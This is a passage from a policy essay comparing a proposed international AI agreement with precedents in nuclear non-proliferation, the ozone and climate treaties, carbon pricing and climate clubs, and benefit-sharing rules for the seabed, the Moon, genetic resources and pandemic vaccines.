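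A country with no influence over the council could still have good reason to join. If the agreement lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, a country of 100 million people would avoid a million expected deaths. But a government that doubts the danger would see itself giving up better medicines and faster growth for little in return. Adding O'Keefe's benefit-sharing to the draft would give such governments a reason to join, provided they could not use the services they received to break the limits.

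The strict terms for leaving are a response to North Korea, which kept its reactors and expertise when it left the nuclear treaty. Under the draft, a country that left would first have to remove or disable its large groups of chips. Probably no one could make the United States or China do this. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. Each would then have to trust the other not to use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

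### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Both proposals rely on a comparison between AI and nuclear technology that many critics reject. According to Hatz's review, researchers who make the comparison usually point out that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause global harm. The two also differ in ways that affect the exchange of restraint for access.

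Accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but it can't reveal that someone has copied an AI model, because the original is still there. Governments could count chips instead. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance. But chip controls are most useful before a company trains a dangerous model, because once the model's files leak, people can run copies on far fewer chips than it took to train.

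Another difference is that a nuclear bomb is a weapon, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. A country can give up bombs and keep its nuclear power stations, but an AI model that helps design medicines may also be able to help design a pathogen. Negotiators would have to separate permitted systems from forbidden ones by what they can do, which is hard to predict, or by the computing power used in training, which is only a rough guide to what they can do. Countries would also give up more by restraining AI, because most had little use for a bomb, while every economy could use better AI.

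Private companies are less of an obstacle than critics suggest. Governments controlled the nuclear weapons covered by the 1968 treaty, while companies build most frontier AI. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers private industry, and Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply. O'Keefe thinks his plan would probably work best if private companies did most of the development, since governments may find it harder to accept limits on their own projects.

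Governments in 1968 also knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Governments today have no comparable evidence about superintelligence, and several works that Hatz reviews treat the lack of agreement about AI's risks as a serious obstacle. This disagreement may matter more than the technical differences, because governments rarely accept intrusive inspections to prevent a danger they doubt.

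Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers a precise vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability, and it can also make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously and show which policies are unlikely to work. For example, many of the works consider an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and conclude that governments could not simply copy the agency, because software is harder to monitor and changes faster than institutions can respond.

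This is a sound defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that nuclear history is a better guide than the history of aviation or chemicals. Hatz included only works that drew lessons about AI from nuclear technology, so their writers already thought the comparison worthwhile. A precedent can also make a proposal respectable without making it more likely to succeed.

The treaty's history is most useful as a warning to countries that do not lead in AI. The non-nuclear states accepted promises of technology and disarmament that specified no amounts or dates, and in 1995 they gave up the power to let the treaty lapse. Countries negotiating over AI could ask for a fixed amount of computing power or money each year, and for an agreement that expires unless its members vote to renew it.

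## Ozone and climate: what a country gains by paying for a shared good

Under treaties to protect the atmosphere, countries pay for something that benefits everyone, including countries that pay nothing. The United States led the way to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but refused to join the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limits greenhouse gases. Both treaties deal with gases that spread around the world and can stay in the air for decades or longer. For the United States, the treaties differed most in how much the country stood to gain for what it spent.

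### What the United States expected to gain

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the sunlight that causes skin cancer.

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) sets out what each treaty seemed likely to bring the United States when its government was deciding on it. The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as cited in a book by Scott Barrett. Sunstein derived the Kyoto figures from a study by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

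| Billions of dollars (1985 prices for Montreal, 1990 prices for Kyoto) | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| US benefit if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| US benefit if only the United States complies | 1,373 | 0 |
| US cost | 21 | 325 |
| US net gain if all parties comply | 3,554 | −313 |
| US net gain if only the United States complies | 1,352 | −325 |

By these estimates, each dollar spent on ozone would bring Americans $170 if everyone complied and $65 if nobody else did. Each dollar spent on Kyoto would bring them less than four cents, even if every party kept its promises. National interest was therefore enough to justify action on ozone without a treaty, but not enough to justify Kyoto.

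The United States still had good reason to want other countries in the ozone treaty. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50% by 2100 without controls. American cuts alone would mainly have delayed the loss, which would still have reached 49% by then because other countries' production was growing. The treaty would limit the loss to 1.2%.

The ozone figures are rough, because they depend on assigning a dollar value to millions of skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and on giving distant benefits nearly as much weight as present ones. Sunstein also gives a worldwide estimate up to 2060, based on a Canadian study, of about $1.1 trillion in benefits. That is less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone, so the results depend heavily on the method. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would still have gained by acting alone.

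The Kyoto figures are more open to dispute. The estimated cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion, if all countries could trade emission permits, to $852 billion if none could. The benefit was small mainly because the treaty would barely have slowed warming, as it set no limits for developing countries. Nordhaus and Boyer put the reduction at 0.03°C by 2100. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, was more hopeful. He calculated that the global benefits should exceed the costs if every party took part and cut emissions in the cheapest way, but he doubted that either would happen.

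The United States also expected less harm from warming than many poorer countries did. An analysis published by the Cato Institute reports that influential studies projected that 2.5°C of warming would do relatively little damage in the United States, China and Russia but enormous damage in India and Africa. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, a reply to Sunstein, Magraw recalls helping to organise a 1990 conference in Malta on who would win and lose from climate change, and says it displeased parts of the US government.

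American politicians may have acted on companies' interests rather than on national totals of costs and benefits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that such totals do not always drive policy, and companies' interests fit the history about as well. By 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, was making progress on substitutes that it could sell worldwide if other countries banned CFCs. American companies expected only costs from Kyoto. In Britain, where a large CFC producer had influence with the government, ministers resisted controls on ozone-depleting chemicals and later favoured controls on greenhouse gases. For the United States, the national total and the companies' interests favoured the same decision on each treaty, so these two treaties cannot show which mattered more.

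### How the Montreal Protocol drew in other countries

The protocol governments signed in 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. This was a compromise between an American proposal to cut 95% and a European one to freeze emissions. Substitutes then proved cheaper than expected, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs.

The treaty also threatened outsiders with a loss of trade. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers this threat the treaty's main incentive. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that had not joined. A country outside the treaty could therefore sell its refrigerators only to other outsiders, and it lost customers each time another country joined. The threat was credible because a trade ban would also help members, by stopping CFC production from moving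 abroad. According to Barrett, members never had to carry out the threat.

Developing countries needed more persuasion. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of the world's CFCs. Many poorer countries also had less to gain, because ozone loss causes skin cancer mainly in people with light skin. The protocol let developing countries increase their use of CFCs up to a set level for ten years, then gave them another ten years to halve that use. From 1990, rich countries paid developing countries' costs of complying through a Multilateral Fund.

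India joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes the decision to India's shrinking export market and the promise of payments. The payments were a bargain for the countries that made them. Rich countries had put $2.27 billion into the protocol's fund by July 2007, while the EPA had expected other countries' participation to be worth an extra $2.2 trillion to the United States alone.

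Every UN member state has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is recovering. The treaty also slowed global warming, because CFCs are greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a study which found that by 2007 it had cut greenhouse emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to. But Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the treaty had the side effect of encouraging companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase those down until 2016.

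### Kyoto's targets and Paris's pledges

The Kyoto Protocol set an emissions limit for each industrial country for 2008 to 2012. Together the limits came to about 5% below 1990 levels. The United States was to cut 7%, Japan 6% and the European Union 8%.

Many of these targets were easier to meet than they seemed. Russia promised to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, but its economic collapse had already cut them by about 30%, and it could sell the unused permits. Germany had already exceeded its promised 8% cut because industry in the former East Germany had shut down. As Sunstein observes, the United States stood to lose by far the most.

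The main American objection was that Kyoto set no limits for China, India and other developing countries. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the US economy. Senators were partly defending American jobs, but the objection also had an environmental basis, because if factories move to countries without limits, their emissions move too.

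Kyoto also had no effective way to punish a country that broke its promise. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could negotiate a looser limit for that period first, or break its promise again. Canada ratified the treaty, was 30% above its target by 2005, and withdrew in 2011.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each country sets for itself. Countries report on their progress and are expected to make a stronger pledge every five years, but nobody can penalise them for missing one. Cihon and colleagues say that negotiators weakened the agreement considerably so that an American president could join without asking the Senate. In *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), Nordhaus objects that voluntary agreements such as Kyoto and Paris invite free riding.

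The pledges have had some success. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, counts 163 parties that have submitted new pledges. It puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans in full, which they are free not to do. Some projections from before the Paris Agreement were above 4°C. The agreement explains only part of the difference, because solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper.

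### America's exits

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later, and left again on 27 January 2026. Libya, Yemen and Iran are the only other countries outside it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In January 2026 the Trump administration also announced that the country would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty underlying Kyoto and Paris. Argus Media's *US exits UN climate change bodies, multiple NGOs* (2026) counted 198 parties to the convention and 194 to Paris.

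The United States is due to leave the convention in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026) and would then be the only UN member outside it. But no other country has followed it out of the Paris Agreement (Resources, *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action*). American politicians who oppose the policy went to Antalya to promise a return (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026). Such reversals are themselves a problem, because other countries cannot rely on the United States to keep a promise after the president who made it leaves office.

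Both sides of this dispute appeal to the national interest of the United States. President Trump said that the bodies he was leaving "no longer serve American interests", according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, replied in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (UN Climate Change, 2026) that the climate treaties are "entirely in its national interests". Trump's argument would have been stronger against Kyoto, which set the United States an expensive target. Under Paris, the country could have chosen a pledge that cost almost nothing, although it would still have faced pressure to pay toward the goal of $300 billion a year for developing countries.

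### Common but differentiated responsibilities

All these treaties reflect the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which holds that all states share a duty but owe different amounts according to their capacity and past contribution to the problem. The case for it is strong, since the United States has emitted more greenhouse gas over its history than any other country and can afford to do more than India.

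The treaties apply the principle in different ways. Montreal gave poorer countries more time and money but required them to reach the same end point. Kyoto set no emissions limits for them. Paris lets each country decide what its circumstances allow.

Kyoto's division of countries became outdated because it relied on a fixed list of industrial countries drawn up in 1992. The list left out South Korea, whose emissions exceeded those of France by the mid-2000s, and China, which soon became the world's largest emitter. Montreal's approach avoids most of this problem because a country that grows rich still has to meet its final target. But it requires rich countries to pay, which was easy when the bill was a few billion dollars and is much harder when it is hundreds of billions a year.

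### The price of a tonne of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it to judge whether rules on cars, power stations and appliances are worth their cost. To calculate it, they have to decide whether to count damage in other countries, so it is an unusually direct measure of how much weight a government gives to harm to foreigners.

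| Administration | Whose damage it counted | Cost per tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | Everyone's | About $50 |
| Trump, first term | Americans' | About $7 |
| Biden, from 2021 | Everyone's | $51 |
| Biden's EPA, from 2023 | Everyone's | $190 |
| Trump, second term | Usually nobody's | Usually no figure |

The first two figures use the same discount rate, so they differ almost entirely because one leaves out damage abroad. If a tonne does $7 of damage at home and $43 abroad, a rule that costs $25 per tonne costs more than the domestic damage it prevents but only half of the total. A government only just willing to adopt the rule would be giving foreign damage about 42% of the weight it gave domestic damage, which is (25 − 7)/43.

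The rise from $51 to $190 has more to do with the weight given to harm to future people. The EPA used newer research on damage and a discount rate of about 2% instead of 3%. At 3%, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today, while at 2% it counts as about $14.

Even the worldwide figures do not count everyone equally. They are totals in dollars, and the models behind them generally put a lower value on a death in a poorer country.

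The main argument for counting only American damage is that Americans pay for their government's rules and its agencies answer to them. Guidance from the budget office in 2003 tells agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and to report any effects abroad separately. A country that counts worldwide damage when others don't also pays for benefits to those countries that they may never return.

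The main self-interested argument for the worldwide figure is reciprocity. Americans suffer from other countries' emissions, and benefit if those countries count American damage too. Canada has based its own figures on the American worldwide ones, which is some evidence that others respond, though Canada is not typical. Damage abroad can also reach Americans through trade, migration and war, and the $7 figure mostly left this out. The moral argument is that emissions harm foreigners, and even Miller, who defends national partiality, accepts a duty not to harm them.

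In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that estimated the worldwide damage from greenhouse emissions. That May the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on emissions except where a law plainly requires it. In practice this usually means agencies count the damage as zero, including the damage to Americans, so the policy goes further than putting Americans first.

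### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, uses a simple model to show how low carbon prices will be if each country considers only itself. If damage is proportional to the size of a country's economy, the best carbon price for a country is its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide social cost of carbon. When the worldwide cost is $50 a tonne, a country with a quarter of the world's output would charge $12.50, and a country with 1% would charge 50 cents. With countries' actual shares of output, the average price would be about 12% of the best price for the world.

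Voluntary coalitions improve on this only slightly. As more countries join, the price each must charge rises further above the price it would choose on its own, so each is more tempted to leave. In a version of the model with identical countries, only coalitions of two or three are stable.

Nordhaus therefore proposes a club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and would each use a tax or permits to reach it. They would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. Without a penalty, the only stable coalitions in his model made minimal cuts. With a fairly low tariff, most countries joined as long as the carbon price was no higher than about $50.

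A higher carbon price is harder to sustain. Suppose that at $25 a tonne a country would cut 20 million tonnes a year, with the cost of each further tonne rising steadily from zero to $25. The cuts would cost it $250 million. If it gained $50 million from the reduced warming, joining the club would cost it $200 million overall. A 3% tariff on $10 billion of exports to the club could cost it $300 million, so it would join. At $100 a tonne it would cut 80 million tonnes, at a cost of $4 billion and a gain of $200 million, for a net cost of $3.8 billion. With the same tariff, it would join only if it exported more than about $127 billion a year to the club.

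A tariff can give a country a reason to join only if club members buy a large share of what it sells. A club of small economies could therefore put little pressure on the United States, but one that included the United States, the European Union and China could put pressure on almost any country.

Barrett doubts that broad tariffs would work as smoothly as Montreal's trade ban. A severe penalty also hurts the countries that impose it, so it is less credible, and countries that thought the rules unfair might retaliate and start a trade war. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a narrower measure, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, based on the emissions from making them. The charge protects European factories from competitors that pay no carbon price, but it puts much less pressure on other governments than a tariff on everything they export.

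### What carries over to AI

A government that took the danger from AI seriously could find that its costs and benefits looked more like those of the ozone agreement than those of Kyoto. At the value of $10 million per expected death that American regulators use, rules that cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $3.4 trillion to living Americans alone. That is close to the benefit the EPA expected from the Montreal Protocol. But American rules would reduce the risk this much only if developers elsewhere did not take over the dangerous work. As with ozone, acting alone might mainly delay the danger, and because Chinese developers are around half a year behind, the delay might be short.

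Governments also agree much less about AI than they did about ozone. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and people could picture a hole in the sky and skin cancer. Negotiators lacked complete proof, since a major American review confirmed the role of CFCs only in 1988, but the cuts were cheap enough to be worth making anyway. Restraint in AI could be very expensive, so governments will probably want stronger evidence before they accept it.

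In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess that evidence, as a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research each year without recommending particular policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

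The climate panel's members, by contrast, are governments, which approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This takes years but makes it awkward for them to deny the findings later. The AI panel can report faster, but governments can ignore it more easily. It also has less access to evidence than climate scientists do, because much of the best evidence about frontier AI is inside a few companies, while anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air.

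A successful panel could help convince each leading government that its rival also takes the danger seriously, but American opposition makes this harder. The climate panel's history also suggests that such a body's findings may not be enough to make governments act. It reported in 1990 that human emissions would warm the planet and was more confident by 1995, yet the Senate rejected Kyoto's approach two years later because of the cost. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, likewise warn that collective action on AI can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem.

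Substitutes are harder to find for AI than they were for CFCs. A refrigerator with a different coolant does the same job, so countries gave up very little by switching. In AI, the same ability often makes a system both useful and dangerous. Substitution could work in some cases, for example if a hospital used a model trained only to read scans. It would not satisfy a government that wanted AI for military advantage, because no safer product offers the same lead over a rival.

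Another difference is that frontier AI changes greatly within one year, while environmental treaties have taken much longer to agree and bring into force. Thirteen years passed between Rowland and Molina's warning and the Montreal Protocol. Cihon and colleagues note that Kyoto took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. But Montreal's members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a decision that binds them all, without each parliament ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement could let members change its testing requirements or computing limits in the same way, if the leading countries trusted one another enough to be bound by such decisions.

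The most serious difference is what a country gains by breaking its promise. A country that secretly made CFCs earned some money, and other countries lost a little ozone. A country that secretly trained a much stronger AI system might gain power over everyone who kept the agreement, and a tariff would hardly deter it. The threat of losing access to chips would deter most countries more, because they import them. It would be weaker against China, which is building its own chip industry, and weakest against the United States, whose companies design the best chips. A club could therefore help bring other countries into an agreement between China and the United States, but it could not replace that agreement.

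The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, has proposed in a report that countries have differentiated duties over AI too. Capacity is a good basis for setting these duties, since a country with no frontier developers can do little to make frontier models safer. But if China claimed lighter duties as a developing country, the United States would object as it did to Kyoto, and more strongly, because it regards China as a military rival. Exempting smaller countries could also be dangerous if AI companies moved their training there, as chemical companies might have moved CFC production.

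The Montreal version would work better. The same safety rules would apply to any project above a given size, wherever it was, and poorer countries would get more time and money to build the agencies that enforce them. The United States and China would bear most of the cost because they have most of the large projects.

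## Legal duties to share: the seabed, space, genetic resources and vaccines

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid poorer countries to stop using harmful chemicals. Some treaties go further and require rich countries to share the income from a resource or, in a pandemic, some of the vaccines their companies make. Governments have drafted several such duties since 1967, but the countries with the most to share have usually weakened them or stayed out of the treaties.

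### Province, heritage and concern

Three phrases in international law sound alike but require quite different things of a state.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind". Article I requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, and leaves all of them free to do so (United Nations, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*). Article II forbids any state to claim the Moon or any other part of space as its own (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Outer Space Treaty*). A state must therefore leave room for others, but the treaty specifies no payment. Lawyers have never settled how much "benefit" requires, and Töpfer (2026) was still working towards a comprehensive interpretation in *For the Benefit of All Peoples* almost 60 years later.

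The common heritage of mankind is a much stronger idea, and it applies to the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which is more than half of the ocean floor. Under the 1982 law of the sea convention, no state or company may own any part of this area, and the rights to its minerals belong to humanity as a whole. The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* requires an international authority to act on humanity's behalf and share the income equitably. States must also cooperate to help developing countries obtain the technology.

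The term "common concern of humankind" refers to a problem rather than a place. The 1992 conventions on climate and biodiversity apply it to climate change and the conservation of living things. Brazil still owns the trees of the Amazon, and the term gives no one else a claim to income from them. But other countries have a legitimate interest in what happens to the trees, and all parties must cooperate to protect biodiversity.

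| Legal idea | Where it applies | Who owns the resource | Does it require states to share income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province of all mankind | Space | Nobody owns the place, and the treaty is silent about what people extract | No |
| Common heritage of mankind | The international seabed | Humanity, until the authority lets a miner take it | Yes |
| Common concern of humankind | Climate change and biodiversity | Usually the state where it is found | No |

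### Pardo's proposal

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, told a General Assembly committee that existing law encouraged countries with the right technology to appropriate the ocean floor. He expected the scramble to be bigger than the colonial one for Asia and Africa and to leave most of the world's resources to "less than a handful of nations".

The resource at stake was manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal that cover about a fifth of the Pacific floor. Pardo relied on calculations by John Mero, which he quoted at length in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). By these estimates, the Pacific's nodules held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, while known reserves on land would last 40 years. Mero put the cost of mining, shipping and processing a ton of nodules at $28.50 and the value of its metals at $40 to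 $100.

In a memorandum to the United Nations that August, Malta had proposed an international agency that would take charge of the seabed as trustee for all countries. The net income would go mainly to poor countries.

Mero's figures were far too optimistic. Companies kept finding copper on land, and nobody has yet mined the nodules commercially. Pardo also worried that metals from the seabed would hold down prices for countries that export minerals. Negotiators later wrote this concern into the treaty, although the interests of mineral exporters differed from those of humanity, since cheaper copper would have helped every poor country that imports it.

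### What industrial states refused in 1982

In 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Negotiators then spent more than a decade on the details. Engo (1977, in *Statement made by Mr. P. B. Engo, Chairman of the First Committee*), who chaired the committee on the seabed, spoke of a common aspiration to bring a "new and universally recognized international legal and economic order" to the oceans.

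The 1982 convention created the International Seabed Authority and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted a site had to propose two of equal estimated value. The Authority would license one to the company and reserve the other for the Enterprise or developing countries.

Parties to the convention also had to fund the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half through loan guarantees, in proportion to their UN dues. If a mine cost $1 billion, a country that paid 25% of the UN budget, as the United States then did, would have lent $125 million without interest and guaranteed another $125 million. Private miners had to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy an equivalent on the open market. The convention capped seabed production to protect mines on land.

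President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. He objected to the compulsory transfer of technology and the cap on production, and he thought the United States would have too little influence for its stake in seabed mining. He also objected to a clause that would eventually let three quarters of the parties change the mining rules for all of them. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

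The complaint about amendments was the strongest, because a new rule could have bound the United States without the Senate's approval. The complaint about technology was weaker than it sounded, since the Enterprise would have paid a fair price. But a company would still have had to equip a competitor that its own government was subsidising.

### The 1994 revision

By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough for it to take effect a year later. Almost all were developing countries, so the Authority was about to open without most of the states that could pay for it or mine the seabed under its rules. Informal talks that began in 1990 produced the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the convention wherever the two conflict.

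| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for the Enterprise | States must fund its first mine | States have no duty to fund any mine |
| How the Enterprise starts | It may mine on its own | It must begin with joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if the market does not supply it | The Enterprise buys it on the market, and states help if that fails |
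| Production | Capped | No cap, but limits on subsidies |
| Later changes to the mining rules | Three quarters of the parties could bind the rest | Ordinary treaty amendments |

Industrial states also gained the power to block decisions. The Authority's 36-member Council includes a group of four large consumers of the metals and a group of four large investors in seabed mining. A decision on substance fails if a majority of either group opposes it, so three countries can block it. The agreement offers one of the consumer seats to the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States.

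Approving a mine is easier than refusing one. When the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of its members vote against it, including a majority in every group. If the Council takes no decision within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

Developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, the reserved sites and the duty to share income, but they gave up a funded Enterprise and a firm claim to technology. This concession brought most industrial states into the system, and developing countries have lost little by it so far because there has been no mining income to share. The 1982 United Nations convention now has 172 parties. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

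### American licences outside the system

A 1980 American law lets the government license American companies to mine the international seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences, and within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary. The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Schuler (2026) reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that a second company's application for the Pacific passed an early check in June.

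Two conservation groups sued in September over the government's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application. They argue that officials withheld documents the law required them to publish (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A win might delay the licence, but it would not settle who owns the nodules.

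In November 2026 the US government awarded its first leases to explore for deep-sea minerals in American waters, after a company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) describes these as federal waters, so the common heritage rules do not apply to them.

The United States argues that it may mine the seabed in international waters because it never joined the convention and because mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas. In effect, it treats the seabed as it treats space, where anyone may extract resources but nobody may own territory. Many other governments reply that the ban on mining without the Authority's permission has become customary law and binds every country. The American position is defensible, because the United States has objected to that ban since before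 the convention existed.

Article 137 forbids parties to the convention to recognise rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside the convention's system. A smelter in Japan, also a party, might therefore be unable to prove that it legally owned nodules it had bought if they were mined outside that system. Article 139 makes each party responsible for companies that have its nationality or that its nationals control, so Canada arguably has a duty to restrain The Metals Company.

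The 1980 law originally included a small duty to share. It taxed seabed metals at 0.75% of their value and put the money aside for payments under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990, before anyone owed it.

### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the idea of common heritage to space. Its parties promise to create an international system for lunar resources when mining is about to become feasible. The system would share the benefits equitably, with special regard for developing countries and countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon.

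These terms were milder than the seabed convention's, since they included no international mining company and no compulsory sale of technology. Even so, the agreement has had only 17 parties since Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. By comparison, more than 110 states belong to the Outer Space Treaty.

The Moon Agreement offered the leading space powers nothing they lacked, and a government lost nothing by staying out. By contrast, a government that disliked the mining rules in the law of the sea convention still had reasons to join, because the convention also settled rights of passage through straits and gave coastal states control of resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Since 2015 the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let companies own what they extract in space.

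### Payment for genetic resources

Later treaties tie sharing to the use of a particular resource. The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010 and in force since 2014, covers genetic resources, such as plants and microbes, that companies use to develop drugs or crops. A company that wants a Kenyan microbe, for example, must get Kenya's informed consent, if Kenya requires it, and agree on terms. These might include a royalty, but the protocol doesn't set a percentage. It has about 140 parties, not including the United States.

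The protocol has a large gap because scientists can now read a microbe's genetic sequence and post it online. A company that downloads the sequence may never need the microbe or Kenya's permission. In 2024 governments agreed on a fund to fill this gap. Large companies that profit from such data are supposed to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, which would be $1 million for a company with revenue of $1 billion. Payment is voluntary, and the first contribution, in 2025, was $1,000.

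No state can give or refuse consent for organisms from the high seas. The high seas treaty of 2023, which took effect on 17 January 2026, instead requires scientists to announce their expeditions in advance and to make samples and data available. Developed countries must also pay into a special fund an amount equal to half their contribution to the treaty's budget, whether or not their companies have earned anything from marine organisms. The parties may later add payments that depend on sales. More than 80 states have joined the treaty. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

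### Pathogen samples for vaccines

Vaccine makers need either a sample of a new virus or its genetic sequence, and outbreaks often begin in countries that cannot afford the vaccines. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2007, after an Australian company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. In 2011, WHO's members agreed that companies receiving samples of pandemic flu would sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in return.

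The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 would extend this exchange to other pathogens. During a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and offer to sell WHO the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need. The agreement's text ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) does not yet define "participating manufacturer".

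Companies made roughly 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. A 20% share would have been about 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, delivered that year. If the makers of 40% of the doses had stayed out, the share would have fallen to about 1.3 billion. Manufacturers could easily stay out in a future pandemic, because the United States is outside the agreement. *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest* reports that the country took no part in the final agreement after announcing that it would leave WHO.

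The last dispute in the 2025 talks was over technology transfer. According to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger duties. The final text promotes transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. Compulsory transfer therefore failed, as it had for the seabed.

The exchange is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on how the exchange will work, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish the annex. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing plans. African countries want the countries that provide samples to keep control of them and of the raw data, and want users to have binding duties from the start. The European Union prefers to connect existing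 laboratories and databases under shared rules, and warns that strict contracts at the earliest stages could slow research. The sides moved closer in talks in September but did not reach consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November governments repeated that they aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

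### Whether states share because they do not know who will profit

States might accept a duty to share only while they do not know who will profit. If ten states have equal chances of winning a single prize worth 100, agreeing in advance to share it equally guarantees each of them 10, and none of them loses anything on average. Once the winner is known, that state would have to give up 90 to keep the same agreement.

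The Outer Space Treaty fits this explanation. In January 1967, when neither superpower could be sure of reaching the Moon first, both agreed that nobody could claim it. The seabed seems to fit too. No state voted against common heritage in 1970, but the United States rejected the detailed rules after American companies had helped to develop and test mining equipment.

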